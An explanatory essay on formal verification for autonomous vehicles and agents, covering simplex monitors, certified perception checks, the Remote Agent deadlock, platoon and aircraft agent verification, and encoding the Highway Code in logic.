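### Proving a monitor instead of the network

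A proof that a car is safe because it follows RSS must also show that the planner always follows RSS, which Hasuo concedes is hard for software built from machine learning and numerical optimisation. The main response is to leave the learned planner unproved and have a simpler system supervise it.

The standard design, called the simplex architecture, has an advanced controller (which can be any neural network), a simple backup controller, and a switch between them. In Hasuo's version, the network drives as long as an RSS condition is true. When the condition is about to fail, the switch hands control to the backup, which carries out the proper response. The safety proof covers only the switch and the backup. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The design also works with an incomplete set of rules, because the network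 keeps driving in situations that no rule covers.

A safety filter changes the network's commands without taking over completely. It can be built with a control barrier function, which Mehdipour and colleagues describe as closely related to invariants. The function measures the remaining safety margin. The filter lets a command through if the margin is not shrinking too quickly for its current size, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that meets this condition.

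These designs protect against bad decisions, but they assume that the output of perception is correct. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) regard this as the main weakness, since perception in a self-driving car is more complicated and error-prone than control. They argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, should not intervene when there is no danger, and should catch real dangers across a wide range of conditions.

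In their view, a conventional monitor can't be verifiable and also keep both false alarms and missed dangers low. Emergency braking systems are fairly simple and seldom interfere, but they may brake too late. RSS can limit both kinds of error, but only by relying on the car's full perception software, which nobody can verify. Waymo's onboard validation layer is AI-based, so by this reasoning it can't be verified either.

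Snow shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Snowflakes reflect lidar pulses, so a monitor that reacts to every nearby reflection will stop the car on an empty road, but one that ignores a small number of reflections may miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can distinguish the two needs complicated software of its own.

Jackson and colleagues' solution is to make the main software supply evidence that its action is safe, and to have the monitor check only the evidence. Finding the evidence may be difficult, but checking it is easy. For a car that intends to continue straight ahead, the process has four steps:

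1. The main software processes the lidar data by any method it likes and removes the points that it takes to be snow.
2. It assembles a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of the remaining lidar points. In the full design, the sensor signs each point cryptographically so that the main software can't invent any.
3. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead, and that the spaces between neighbouring points are small enough.
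4. If all the checks pass, the car continues. If not, the monitor blocks the action.

A lidar reading from 40 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam over that distance. If such beams fill the lane with only small gaps between them, any obstacle wider and taller than the gaps must block at least one. If the main software mistakes a real obstacle for snow and discards its points, the certificate will have a hole in it and the monitor will reject it. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly, and used an automated prover, Z3, to confirm the key geometric step for rows of up to about 100 points.

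In tests on a one-tenth-scale model car, the monitor accepted the certificate when confetti fell in front of the car as snow, and the car could continue. The main software was then altered so that it wrongly discarded thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and blocked the car.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the software that produced the certificate had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. That ratio can be misleading, because only 98 of the 2,162 lines were specific to the task and the other 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries. But an engineer who wanted to verify the whole system would have to verify the libraries too, and a production system with neural networks would be far larger.

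Jackson and colleagues also built a monitor for lane markings, which checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several errors in lane detection, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct lines because the paint had faded or other cars were in the way. In another test, they raised a strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a lane line to the camera. A version of the monitor that also used lidar rejected the strip because it was not on the ground. They had not verified either of these monitors and say the lane tests were not exhaustive.

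Even the verified monitor establishes only that the road ahead is clear now. A van could still drive into it a second later, although Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for crossing traffic. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. It would have approved most of the violations in Waymo's record, because the road beside a stopped school bus is often physically clear.

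The approach also assumes that the main software can justify its action with evidence. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with end-to-end networks, which do not select lidar points as a by-product, so their developers would have to add a component to select them. That component could also be a network, since the monitor does not rely on it being correct. But when the component fails to produce a good certificate, the car brakes even if the road is clear, and sudden braking on a freeway is dangerous.

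Fulton and colleagues combined a monitor with an end-to-end network, although in a video game. Their system, FOSSIL, learned to play *Road Runner* from raw images. Separate software located the dangerous objects by comparing the image with stored templates, and a monitor derived from a logical formula blocked unsafe moves. The network could still learn things that the formula left out, such as where to collect bird seed. They also tried penalising the network each time it attempted an unsafe move, to teach it to avoid them. The penalised network played worse and did not learn to stay away from danger, so it still needed the monitor.

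Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network directly. Fulton and colleagues report that most such work on image networks checks whether small changes to an image can alter the output. This is useful, but it covers little of what matters in driving, where the important requirements extend over time (for example, the vehicle must still account for a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked car). According to Jackson and colleagues, writing in 2021, nobody had shown that these methods could handle networks of industrial size. They also saw a deeper problem in that it is unclear what one would want to prove about perception. Developers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians precisely because they can't write down an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

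### The cost of proof

For a long time, one of the strongest objections to formal proof was the work it required. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent 25 to 30 person-years writing about 200,000 lines of proof. Driving software is much larger and changes with every release. Jackson and colleagues designed their monitor to be tiny largely for this reason.

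AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs in pure mathematics, which makes this objection much weaker. Proofs about vehicle software are a different subject, but they take a similar kind of work: breaking a large claim into many small steps that a computer can check.

If writing proofs takes much less effort, several of the problems described here become much easier. Hasuo worried that a comprehensive set of RSS rules would take enormous effort, because each of the many driving situations needs a proof. AI agents could do much of that work, and a rule, once proved, would not need to be proved again. Developers could also verify larger monitors, such as the 325-line one for lane markings, repeat the proofs for every release, and use more realistic models of tyres and brakes.

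Making proofs easier to produce does not help much in deciding what to prove. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says before anyone checks its proof by computer, but Mehdipour and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow complex and sometimes conflicting road rules. An AI system could prove that a vehicle meets a badly chosen specification as quickly as a good one, and a person would still have to read the specification and notice the mistake.

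A proof also depends on physical assumptions that computation on a model can't check, such as how hard the car ahead can brake or whether the road is wet. Engineers have to measure these things, and regulators have to decide how cautious the assumed values should be. Perception is probably the largest gap, because a developer who can't define "pedestrian" exactly can't state a theorem for the AI to prove.

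## Checking the program that makes the decisions

Even if engineers prove that a vehicle always brakes in time, the program that chooses what it does next can still have a fault. NASA had this problem with Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried out the plans and diagnosed failures without step-by-step commands from Earth. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Less than a day later the Executive, the part that carried out the plans, froze.

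### The Remote Agent deadlock

Model checking had found the same kind of error two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the Executive in 1997, during its development. They used SPIN, a model checker for programs whose tasks run at the same time. Turning about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week, although a typical search lasted 20 seconds at most. They found five errors. Four could occur only when tasks interrupted each other at an unlucky moment, and the fifth just made some code run twice.

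One of the four was in a background task that checks whether conditions on the spacecraft are still what the other tasks need. If nothing has changed, it goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. The error happens like this:

1. The task looks for new signals and finds none.
2. Before it goes to sleep, something on the spacecraft goes wrong and a signal goes out.
3. The task goes to sleep anyway, because it has already done its check, and misses the signal.

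Havelund and colleagues recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt. But programmers repeated the faulty pattern in another part of the Executive, which they wrote after the 1997 verification ended. In flight, a task missed a signal and went to sleep. A second task was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could wake the other. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this deadlock, because it depends on very precise timing.

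The flight engineers used data from the spacecraft to find the cause within a day. They wrote a patch, but mission managers decided not to send it because it had had little testing and the error was unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday.

Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another group modelled them in Java and ran Java PathFinder, a tool they had developed after the 1997 work to make modelling less laborious. It reported the deadlock. The test was not fully independent, because people in both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997. The case is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses, but only in code that somebody has chosen to check.

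### How a car joins a platoon

SPIN found faults in how the Executive's tasks took turns. To check the reasons for a decision, engineers need a program that stores those reasons, such as a BDI agent. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere have developed GWENDOLEN, a programming language for these agents, and AJPF, a model checker built on a later version of Java PathFinder. In GWENDOLEN, a belief is an entry that a sensor reading or a message can add to the agent's database, and an intention is a list of steps that the agent has yet to carry out.

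Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, used both tools on a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically. A car joins in the middle of the line as follows:

1. The car asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader tells that vehicle to drop back. Once the gap is about 17 metres, the leader sends the car an agreement.
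3. The car's own driver steers into the gap.
4. Automatic speed control takes over and brings the car closer to the vehicle ahead.
5. When the distance is less than 20 metres, automatic steering takes over and the car reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells the vehicle behind to close the gap to about 5 metres, then confirms that the car has joined.

The agent decides when each step should happen and leaves the steering and braking to ordinary control software. Its decisions come from plans, each of which has a trigger, a guard (the conditions under which the plan applies) and a body (the steps to carry out). Here is the first plan for joining, slightly shortened:

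| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+!joining(X, Y) [achieve]` | Trigger: the agent acquires the goal that car X should join in front of vehicle Y. The word "achieve" means that it keeps the goal until it believes the goal is met. |
| `B name(X), ~B join_agreement(X, Y)` | Guard: it believes that it is car X, and it has no belief that the leader has agreed. |
| `+!speed_contr(0), +!steering_contr(0)` | Body: put speed and steering under the driver's control. |
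| `.send(leader, :tell, join_req(X, Y))` | Ask the leader for a place. |
| `*join_agreement(X, Y)` | Wait until the agent believes that the leader has agreed. |

The second plan has the same trigger, but applies at a later stage:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `B join_agreement(X, Y), ~B changed_lane` | Guard: the agent believes that the leader has agreed, and has no belief that the car has changed lanes. |
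| `~G set_spacing(Z) [achieve]` | It also has no unfinished goal of adjusting its distance from another vehicle. |
| `+!speed_contr(0), +!steering_contr(0)` | Body: keep speed and steering under the driver's control. |
| `perf(changing_lane(1))` | Start the lane change. |
| `*changed_lane` | Wait until the agent believes that the car has changed lanes. |

The symbol `~B` means that a belief is missing from the database, which is different from believing the opposite. A car with no information about its lane therefore satisfies `~B changed_lane`.

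As long as the goal remains, the agent keeps looking for the first plan whose guard is true, so the plans don't run in a fixed order. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the first plan applies again, and the agent returns control to the driver and sends a new request. If the car is already within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead when it changes lanes, as it would be in a 17-metre gap, another plan turns on automatic speed and steering together.

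### Specifications about beliefs

Because the agent's beliefs and goals are data, a specification can refer to them. One requirement is that a car must not start to change lanes before the leader agrees:

□(G join → (¬D change lane W B agreed))

Here G means that the agent has a goal, D that it performs an action, and B that it believes something, while W means "unless". The formula requires that an agent with the goal of joining never starts the lane change unless it already believes that the leader has agreed.

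Kamali and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which an agent that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lanes:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreed) → □¬D change lane

The second formula is weaker than it looks because it only restricts cases where no agreement ever arrives. If the car changes lanes immediately and the agreement arrives ten seconds later, that breaks the first formula but not the second. Most of the other safety properties in the paper use the weaker form for brevity, and a developer who wanted to use them as evidence for a regulator should write out the stronger one.

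Properties can also involve the agent's intentions. For example, if intending to send a join request always eventually leads the agent to believe that the leader has agreed, then the agent must eventually start to change lanes.

### Separating decisions from timing

AJPF runs the actual agent program through every sequence of inputs that a model of its surroundings allows. This is valuable for certification because Kamali and colleagues checked the same code that drove the cars in their simulator. But AJPF is too slow to check several agents together, and it has no clock. Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, is much faster, but it checks a model of the program instead of the program itself.

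They therefore divided the work. For AJPF, they removed the time limits from their models of the vehicle and its communications, so that "a reply arrives within three seconds" became "a reply eventually arrives". The models without time limits allow everything that the timed models allow, and more, so an agent that behaves correctly in all of those cases also does so when the limits are restored. However, AJPF may report a failure that could never happen with the real timing.

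For Uppaal, they kept the clocks and replaced each agent with a simple state machine with the same inputs and outputs but no beliefs or intentions. They then proved that if the agents pass the first check and the timed system passes the second, the whole platoon satisfies both sets of requirements. The proof assumes that the agent's reasoning takes practically no time, so removing it doesn't affect the timing.

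It also assumes that no formula mixes belief with time. The tools can verify "The car joins within 90 seconds, and the agent believes that the leader has agreed" because each can check one half. They can't verify "Within five seconds of the leader's confirmation, the agent believes that it has joined", even by combining their results, because AJPF can't count the seconds and Uppaal's model no longer contains the belief. Kamali and colleagues had no platoon requirements of this kind, but they are common in ordinary driving. For example, a car has to form the belief that a pedestrian is ahead soon enough to stop.

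### What the platoon checks covered

The journal version, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), describes an agent with 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions or messages. Exploring the agent with AJPF produced 1,396 states. The researchers reduced these to 34 by removing the internal beliefs and merging equivalent states, then built a 29-state Uppaal model from them by hand. This manual step is a weakness because the proof that joins the two checks requires the model to have the same inputs and outputs as the code, and neither tool would detect a mismatch.

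They checked these properties, among others:

| Tool | Property |
|---|---|
| AJPF | The agent never starts to change lanes if it never believes that the leader has agreed. |
| AJPF | It never turns on automatic speed control if it never believes that the car has changed lanes. |
| AJPF | It never turns on automatic steering if it never believes that the car is close enough to the one ahead. |
| AJPF | When leaving, it never turns off automatic speed control if it never believes that the leader has agreed. |
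| Uppaal | The leader agrees only after the vehicle behind has opened a gap. |
| Uppaal | The gap has closed again by the time the car has finished joining. |
| Uppaal | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and leaving between 30 and 50. |

Uppaal took less than three seconds for a leader and three followers. AJPF took about 12 hours in the 2016 version and about 20 minutes in 2017, although the later paper's conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. The limits for joining are hard to reconcile with the durations Kamali and colleagues list for each step, which total 30 to 70 seconds. The full model probably includes waiting time they don't list.

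An early version of the agent had no plan for a driver who failed to change lanes, and AJPF did not reveal this. The model of the car's surroundings always signalled that the lane change had succeeded, so a failed change never arose during the check. The researchers found the problem in a driving simulator and corrected both the model and the agent.

The checks still assume that every message arrives. If communication fails, the platoon is supposed to break up, but the verified code has no procedure for this. When Kamali and colleagues added one, together with a procedure for temporary delays, the number of states grew so much that AJPF couldn't verify any property. This gap is serious because a car travelling at 25 m/s covers a 5-metre spacing in a fifth of a second, so a platoon most needs reliable decisions when it loses contact. Theorem proving might be a better way to cover this case,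 because a proof based on an invariant avoids searching through every state.

Another assumption was that drivers change lanes safely. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) replaced this with a model of the space on the road. Each car has a "reservation", which covers the car itself and its braking distance. To change lanes, it first places a "claim" on the space it wants, much like using an indicator. It turns the claim into a reservation only if the space doesn't overlap any other car's claim or reservation. The agent's code needed only minor changes, and the researchers could reuse the earlier results about its decisions and an existing proof about lane changes. They mainly had to check the timing again.

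AJPF can't check a learned planner, which has no written plans or stored beliefs. But the method could apply to a small agent that sits above a neural network and makes a few high-level choices, such as when to join a platoon or ask for help.

### Aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Aircraft are a harder test than platoons because they must follow public rules, whereas a platoon's joining procedure is agreed privately between its vehicles. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues proposed that, as one piece of evidence for certification, a manufacturer could show that an unmanned aircraft's agent follows the rules a pilot has to learn.

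One study used three of the British Rules of the Air. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, must turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict. A simple model of the aircraft passed all three checks in the SPIN model checker within milliseconds. An agent with 44 plans, written in the GWENDOLEN programming language, also passed, but the AJPF model checker needed minutes or hours for each rule.

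Webster and colleagues tested the method by introducing a typical programming error. The agent normally gives avoiding a collision priority over following its route. When they removed that priority, the aircraft turned right to avoid another aircraft and then left again to follow its route. AJPF found the fault. It has also found unintentional errors. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes one in a satellite agent, which could try to move to two positions at once if a new instruction arrived while it was recovering from a broken fuel line.

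Webster and colleagues then considered a case in which a good pilot would break the rule to turn right. Suppose an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. The two aircraft face each other, so a right turn would take the agent's aircraft towards the same side, and the agent should turn left instead. Once they had added plans for this case, the original formula no longer applied, because it always required a right turn. They replaced it with three formulas, one for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn right, one for an aircraft that intends to turn left and one for an aircraft whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

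The exception is sensible, but the researchers changed the program and the specification together, so someone who understands flying has to judge whether the new rule is right. Translating the Highway Code's rules for junctions into logic raises similar questions.

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a later study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, extended the work to 23 properties, some based on interviews with experts about good piloting. Three different rules about avoiding collisions became the same formula: if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula omits the right turn, which a separate route planner handles. The study assumes that this planner works and that the sensors are accurate.

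Webster and colleagues also built a more physical model to check that the aircraft never came within 500 feet of another. In their basic example, the model checker AJPF examined a single flight in which the sensor detected an oncoming aircraft 20,000 feet away. They acknowledge that this is close to an ordinary test, although AJPF examines every step of the flight.

### Never knowingly unsafe

*Verifying autonomous systems* expresses the general claim behind these results as a formula:

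B(φ → ♦bad) → □¬I φ

Here ♦ means "eventually" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend φ. Taken literally, this is too strict. A car that once believed that pulling out would cause a crash could never intend to pull out again, even after the road had cleared. A better version is

□(B(φ → ♦bad) → ¬I φ)

which rules out the intention only while the agent has the belief. In words, the agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe option.

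The AJPF properties in the table can all hold even when the agent acts on a false belief, because they only restrict what it does without the relevant belief. Suppose a driver joining the platoon begins to change lanes, hesitates and moves back, but a sensor reports that the lane change is complete. The agent now believes the car is in the platoon's lane, so it turns on automatic speed control in the wrong lane. If it also believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it turns on automatic steering and tells the leader that it has joined. The leader then instructs the vehicle behind to close the gap, perhaps just as the driver tries again to change lanes. An agent that trusted a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus, as Waymo's car did in Austin, would also have satisfied properties of this kind.

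The standard still helps engineers by showing which beliefs safety depends on. In the platoon, the main ones are that the leader has agreed, that the car has changed lanes and that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. The AJPF result covers only the agent's beliefs, but if engineers can also show that the lane sensor never wrongly reports a completed lane change, they can conclude that the car never turns on automatic speed control before it has actually changed lanes. *Verifying autonomous systems* uses the same reasoning for a rescue robot that leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. One of those beliefs must be true if the robot's sensors are accurate, but if they miss someone under the rubble, the robot can leave a survivor behind without violating its specification.

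A more awkward problem is that an agent can meet the standard through ignorance. An agent with no plan for turning sensor readings into beliefs about danger would pass easily, because it would never believe that anything was dangerous. Negligence law addresses this problem in people by holding them responsible for what a careful person would have noticed, and an agent needs a similar duty to look for danger.

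Webster and colleagues include requirements of this kind. Their agent must keep asking its subsystems about air traffic control, fuel and position, and, while in the air, about nearby aircraft. But the formulas require only that it always eventually asks again, so an agent that checked for other aircraft once an hour would satisfy them. A useful requirement would set a deadline, such as one check every second. It would then combine belief with time, a combination the platoon study had to exclude.

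## Writing the rules of the road in logic

A proof needs a specification, and for a car on a public road, traffic law already provides much of it. Lawmakers wrote that law for people, so someone has to translate it into logic. Much of the research on this uses the Highway Code, the official guide to British roads, which has 307 rules. Breaking a rule that contains the word MUST is an offence. Rules that say "should" are advice, though a court can treat a driver's failure to follow them as evidence.

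Rule 171 is a useful test because it combines an exact instruction with a vague one. Where a junction has both a stop sign and an unbroken white line painted across the driver's lane, drivers "MUST stop behind the line". The rule then tells them to "wait for a safe gap in the traffic" before moving off.

### Rule 171 as a program

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) use rule 171 to show how people and cars could use the same version of the Highway Code. They write rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer translates into Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. A car can query a Prolog program about whether an action is allowed, and the program searches for a chain of rules showing that it is.

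Sartor and Wyner published code for the first half of the rule in a follow-up paper, *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025):

| Logical English | Prolog |
|---|---|
| a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction | `must(A, 'stop behind the line at a junction') :-` |
| if the vehicle is at the junction | `is_at(A, 'the junction'),` |
| and the vehicle sees stop sign | `sees(A, 'stop sign'),` |
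| and the vehicle sees solid white line across the road | `sees(A, 'solid white line across the road').` |

A stands for any vehicle, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The translation is clean because its conditions match the rule's and a camera can check each of them. But "stop behind the line" is only a label in the program, so the rest of the car's software has to define where the line is and what counts as stopping.

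The code also doesn't represent time. A car that has stopped is still at the junction and still detects the sign, so the program keeps answering that it must stop. Sartor and colleagues address this with a second query, run once the car is next to the sign, which checks whether it can enter the junction. Their printed example allows entry to an ambulance, or to a vehicle with a green light, if it doesn't have to give way to anyone. An ordinary car at a stop sign has no green light, so under those two rules alone it would wait forever. They offer the rules only as examples, but both the printed example and the later code omit the rule that would let the car go, which needs a definition of "safe gap".

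A translation can also lose meaning in less obvious ways. Rule 170 advises drivers to give way to pedestrians crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. In Sartor and Wyner's Prolog version, a car at a junction should give way if anyone is crossing or waiting to cross. The code doesn't specify which road, or whether the car is turning.

### Order and time

Temporal logic can express what the Prolog rule leaves out. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, reproduce a version of rule 171 from earlier work by Alves, Dennis and Fisher. Slightly shortened, it is

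stop sign → □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter)))

where U means "until". At a junction with a stop sign, the car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters. This covers both halves of the rule, although "gap" is still an undefined label.

The formula has a fault, and it is in the half of the rule that looked easy. In standard temporal logic, "p until q" is already true if q is true now. If a car arrives and finds a safe gap, it can drive straight over the line without stopping and break nothing in the inner part of the formula. That is the offence the word MUST is there to prevent. A better version for a single junction is

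(¬enter W stopped) ∧ □(enter → gap)

The car does not enter unless it has first stopped, and it enters only when there is a gap.

This kind of temporal logic handles the order of events but not how long they take. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues,

slow down U[0,5] stop

means that the car keeps slowing down until it stops, and stops within five seconds. Signal temporal logic also compares measured quantities, such as the car's speed and the speed limit, and can score how well the car complies. If the limit is 30 mph and the car never exceeds 28, it satisfies the rule with 2 mph to spare. Planning software can use that score to prefer paths that are comfortably legal.

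### Lanes and junctions

A gap is a stretch of road, so Schwammberger and Alves define it in a spatial logic. Their model divides roads into lane segments and crossing segments. Cars reserve and claim space as in the 2018 platoon study. Their formula for a safe gap at a junction is, in substance,

(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ cs ∧ ℓ ≥ size)

Here re(E) is the space that car E has reserved, cs is space on the junction, ℓ is length, and ⌢ means "followed along the lane by". Read from left to right, the formula means that the car is in its lane, with some free lane in front of it and then a free stretch of junction at least as long as the car.

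The formula specifies exactly where the gap has to be, but it establishes only that the car would fit. The junction would still count as empty if a van were one second away. Schwammberger and Alves have a separate check for vehicles whose reservations or claims overlap the car's intended path, which could detect the van. But human drivers do not transmit their claims, so the car has to guess them from indicators and movement. Pedestrians are even harder to handle because the model has no pavements, so it can represent a pedestrian only as a dot on the road that is either present or absent.

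In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), Alves and Schwammberger turn rule 171 into a timed automaton, a state machine with a clock. The car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" to "on the junction", and the spatial formula controls the last step. They acknowledge that the right gap size depends on the road surface, the weather and the car's brakes, and leave the value open.

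### Overtaking in Isabelle

None of these formulas guarantees that the car's software applies a word such as "overtaking" correctly. Higher-order logic is useful here because it can treat a vehicle's whole path, meaning its position at every moment, as a single object. A theorem of the general type one would want is

∀path: check(path) ↔ overtakes(path)

where ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "exactly when". "Overtakes" is a written definition that lawyers and engineers can argue about, and "check" is a program that examines a vehicle's recorded positions. The theorem guarantees that the program agrees with the definition on every possible path, including paths that nobody has tested.

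Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, to study overtaking under German law. According to Schwammberger and Alves, Rizaldi's team wrote three rules in temporal logic, verified them formally in Isabelle, and monitored a vehicle's compliance with a rule. Mehdipour and colleagues add that legal and engineering analysis gave the terms in the formulas their concrete meaning.

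### Exceptions and conflicting duties

Traffic rules have exceptions, so Sartor and Wyner's version of rule 171 applies only if there is no exception for the vehicle. In Prolog, "not" means that the program has failed to find a proof, so the rule applies by default unless the program can prove an exception. There are exceptions for emergency vehicles and for any other vehicle with a "justification", such as taking a patient to hospital.

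The code as printed accepts any justification, and the paper's examples include being short of time. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as work in progress, and intend a "validator", in the role of a police officer or judge, to decide afterwards whether the car deserves a penalty. The car also has a stock of penalty points and may break a rule only if it has enough left to cover the penalty. That seems a poor test for a stop sign, because the danger to other people doesn't depend on how many points the car has. As a further safeguard, a car that detects someone it might hit keeps to the rules. But this works only if the car detects the person, and one reason to stop at a junction is to have time to look for people.

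Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions in a more orderly way. "Deontic" means that it has symbols for duties, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues used it for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. A simplified example is:

- r₁: normally, overtaking on the left is forbidden.
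- r₂: if the car ahead is turning right, overtaking on the left is normally permitted.
- r₂ > r₁

The last line means that r₂ takes precedence when both rules apply. Without it, the rules would contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The ranking also lets a lawmaker add an exception without rewriting the original rule.

Someone still has to find the conflicts between rules. Alves and Schwammberger give the example of a red light, which forbids a car to proceed, next to a green arrow, which allows it to turn. They plan to run the automata for different rules together in the model checker Uppaal to search for situations where one rule requires what another forbids.

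### What happened in tests

Researchers have tested most of these encodings only lightly. Schwammberger and Alves formalised three of the 14 junction rules and left simulation for future work. Sartor and colleagues tested theirs in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, where running a red light counted as a "punishable" violation for a car and a "mitigated" one for an ambulance. They reported no error rates.

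The broadest encoding is RoTRA, the "Rules of the Road Advisor". In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules by hand and wrote 313 Prolog rules. They split some rules into several and left out others, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor light, so the similar totals are a coincidence. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs and intentions, gets back a list of actions marked "must" or "should", and then decides what to do.

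They tested two simulated cars that both tried to finish as quickly as possible. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" items:

| Scenario | Car that follows "must" and "should" | Car that follows only "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys it | Obeys it |
| Overtaking | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
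| Right turn | Waits for oncoming traffic | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

Collenette and colleagues would fail the second car in a driving test, even though they consider its driving technically legal. A developer who encoded only the legally binding rules, which are generally easier to formalise, would therefore leave out much of what keeps people safe. The experiment covered only three scenarios in a grid world where the cars' beliefs were accurate, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

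Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. For a car approaching a red light, RoTRA returned a result in about a thousandth of a second on a 2020 desktop computer. Collenette and colleagues report that Bhuiyan's team, working on the Queensland rules, simulated overtaking manoeuvres and had experts interpret them, to see whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe.

Translating the rules into logic is also becoming less laborious. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to translate junction rules into Logical English. Its output varied between attempts, so they gave it a worked example, rule 171, and added a step to correct errors. Current models are much more capable and could probably draft a translation of a whole highway code quickly. People would still need to check the draft for mistakes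 like the one in the stop-sign formula, which is easy to miss because the formula reads so naturally.

### The objection from open texture

"Safe gap" has open texture, meaning that nobody can fully remove its vagueness in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and that lawmakers can't foresee all the doubtful ones. If he is right, any exact formula for a safe gap will sometimes differ from a court's decision, so proving that a car satisfies the formula would not prove that it obeys the law.

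The Highway Code uses many such words. Whiteside (2021) collected several in slides for the self-driving company FiveAI, including advice to drive "slowly" in a school area and "particularly slowly" on some bends in wet or icy conditions. The Code's numerical advice can also be incomplete. It recommends a two-second gap behind the car in front, at least doubled on wet roads and "increased still further" on icy ones. At 25 m/s, that means 50 metres in the dry, at least 100 in the wet, and an unspecified larger distance on ice.

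RoTRA leaves the vague words in the rules as they are. For example, when a car has left its fog lights on in clear air, RoTRA returns four things that the car must do: turn off the fog lights, show consideration for others, drive with care and attention, and not drive dangerously. A computer can carry out only the first directly. Collenette and colleagues put the definition of "considerate" outside the scope of their work, which also complicates their verdict on the "morally bankrupt" car. Consideration is a "must", so the car broke a binding rule when it turned across the traffic, but the program could not recognise that.

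One reply is to replace the vague words with numbers, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for the duty to keep a safe distance. SWI-Prolog's *safe gap*, a short demonstration file in Logical English, does this for the gap at a junction:

minimum gap = standard gap − (time of day + weather + visibility + road)

Each item in the brackets scores 1 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones. The standard gap is 5, though the file gives no units. A gap of 4 is safe on a fine day, when the minimum is 5 − 4 = 1, but too small on a rainy, icy night, when the minimum is 5 − 0 = 5.

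Those answers look sensible, but the program gets other cases wrong. On a bright morning with clear visibility and an icy road, daylight and visibility score 1 each, which makes the minimum gap 3. The program would therefore accept a gap of 4 on ice, because the formula lets good light make up for poor grip. The file is a toy, and a better formula would use speeds and braking distances. It shows that a precise rule can still be wrong, but anyone who reads the rule can find the error and correct it, which is harder with a neural network.

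A regulator can also choose a formula that errs on the side of caution. If the minimum gap is so large that no reasonable person would call it unsafe, a proof that the car always waits for a gap that large is valuable, even though the formula doesn't capture the full meaning of "safe". However, the car will sometimes wait when a good driver would go, and on a busy road it may block the junction. This approach works for gaps, speeds and distances, but it is much less promising for "considerate", because there is no single quantity to be cautious about.

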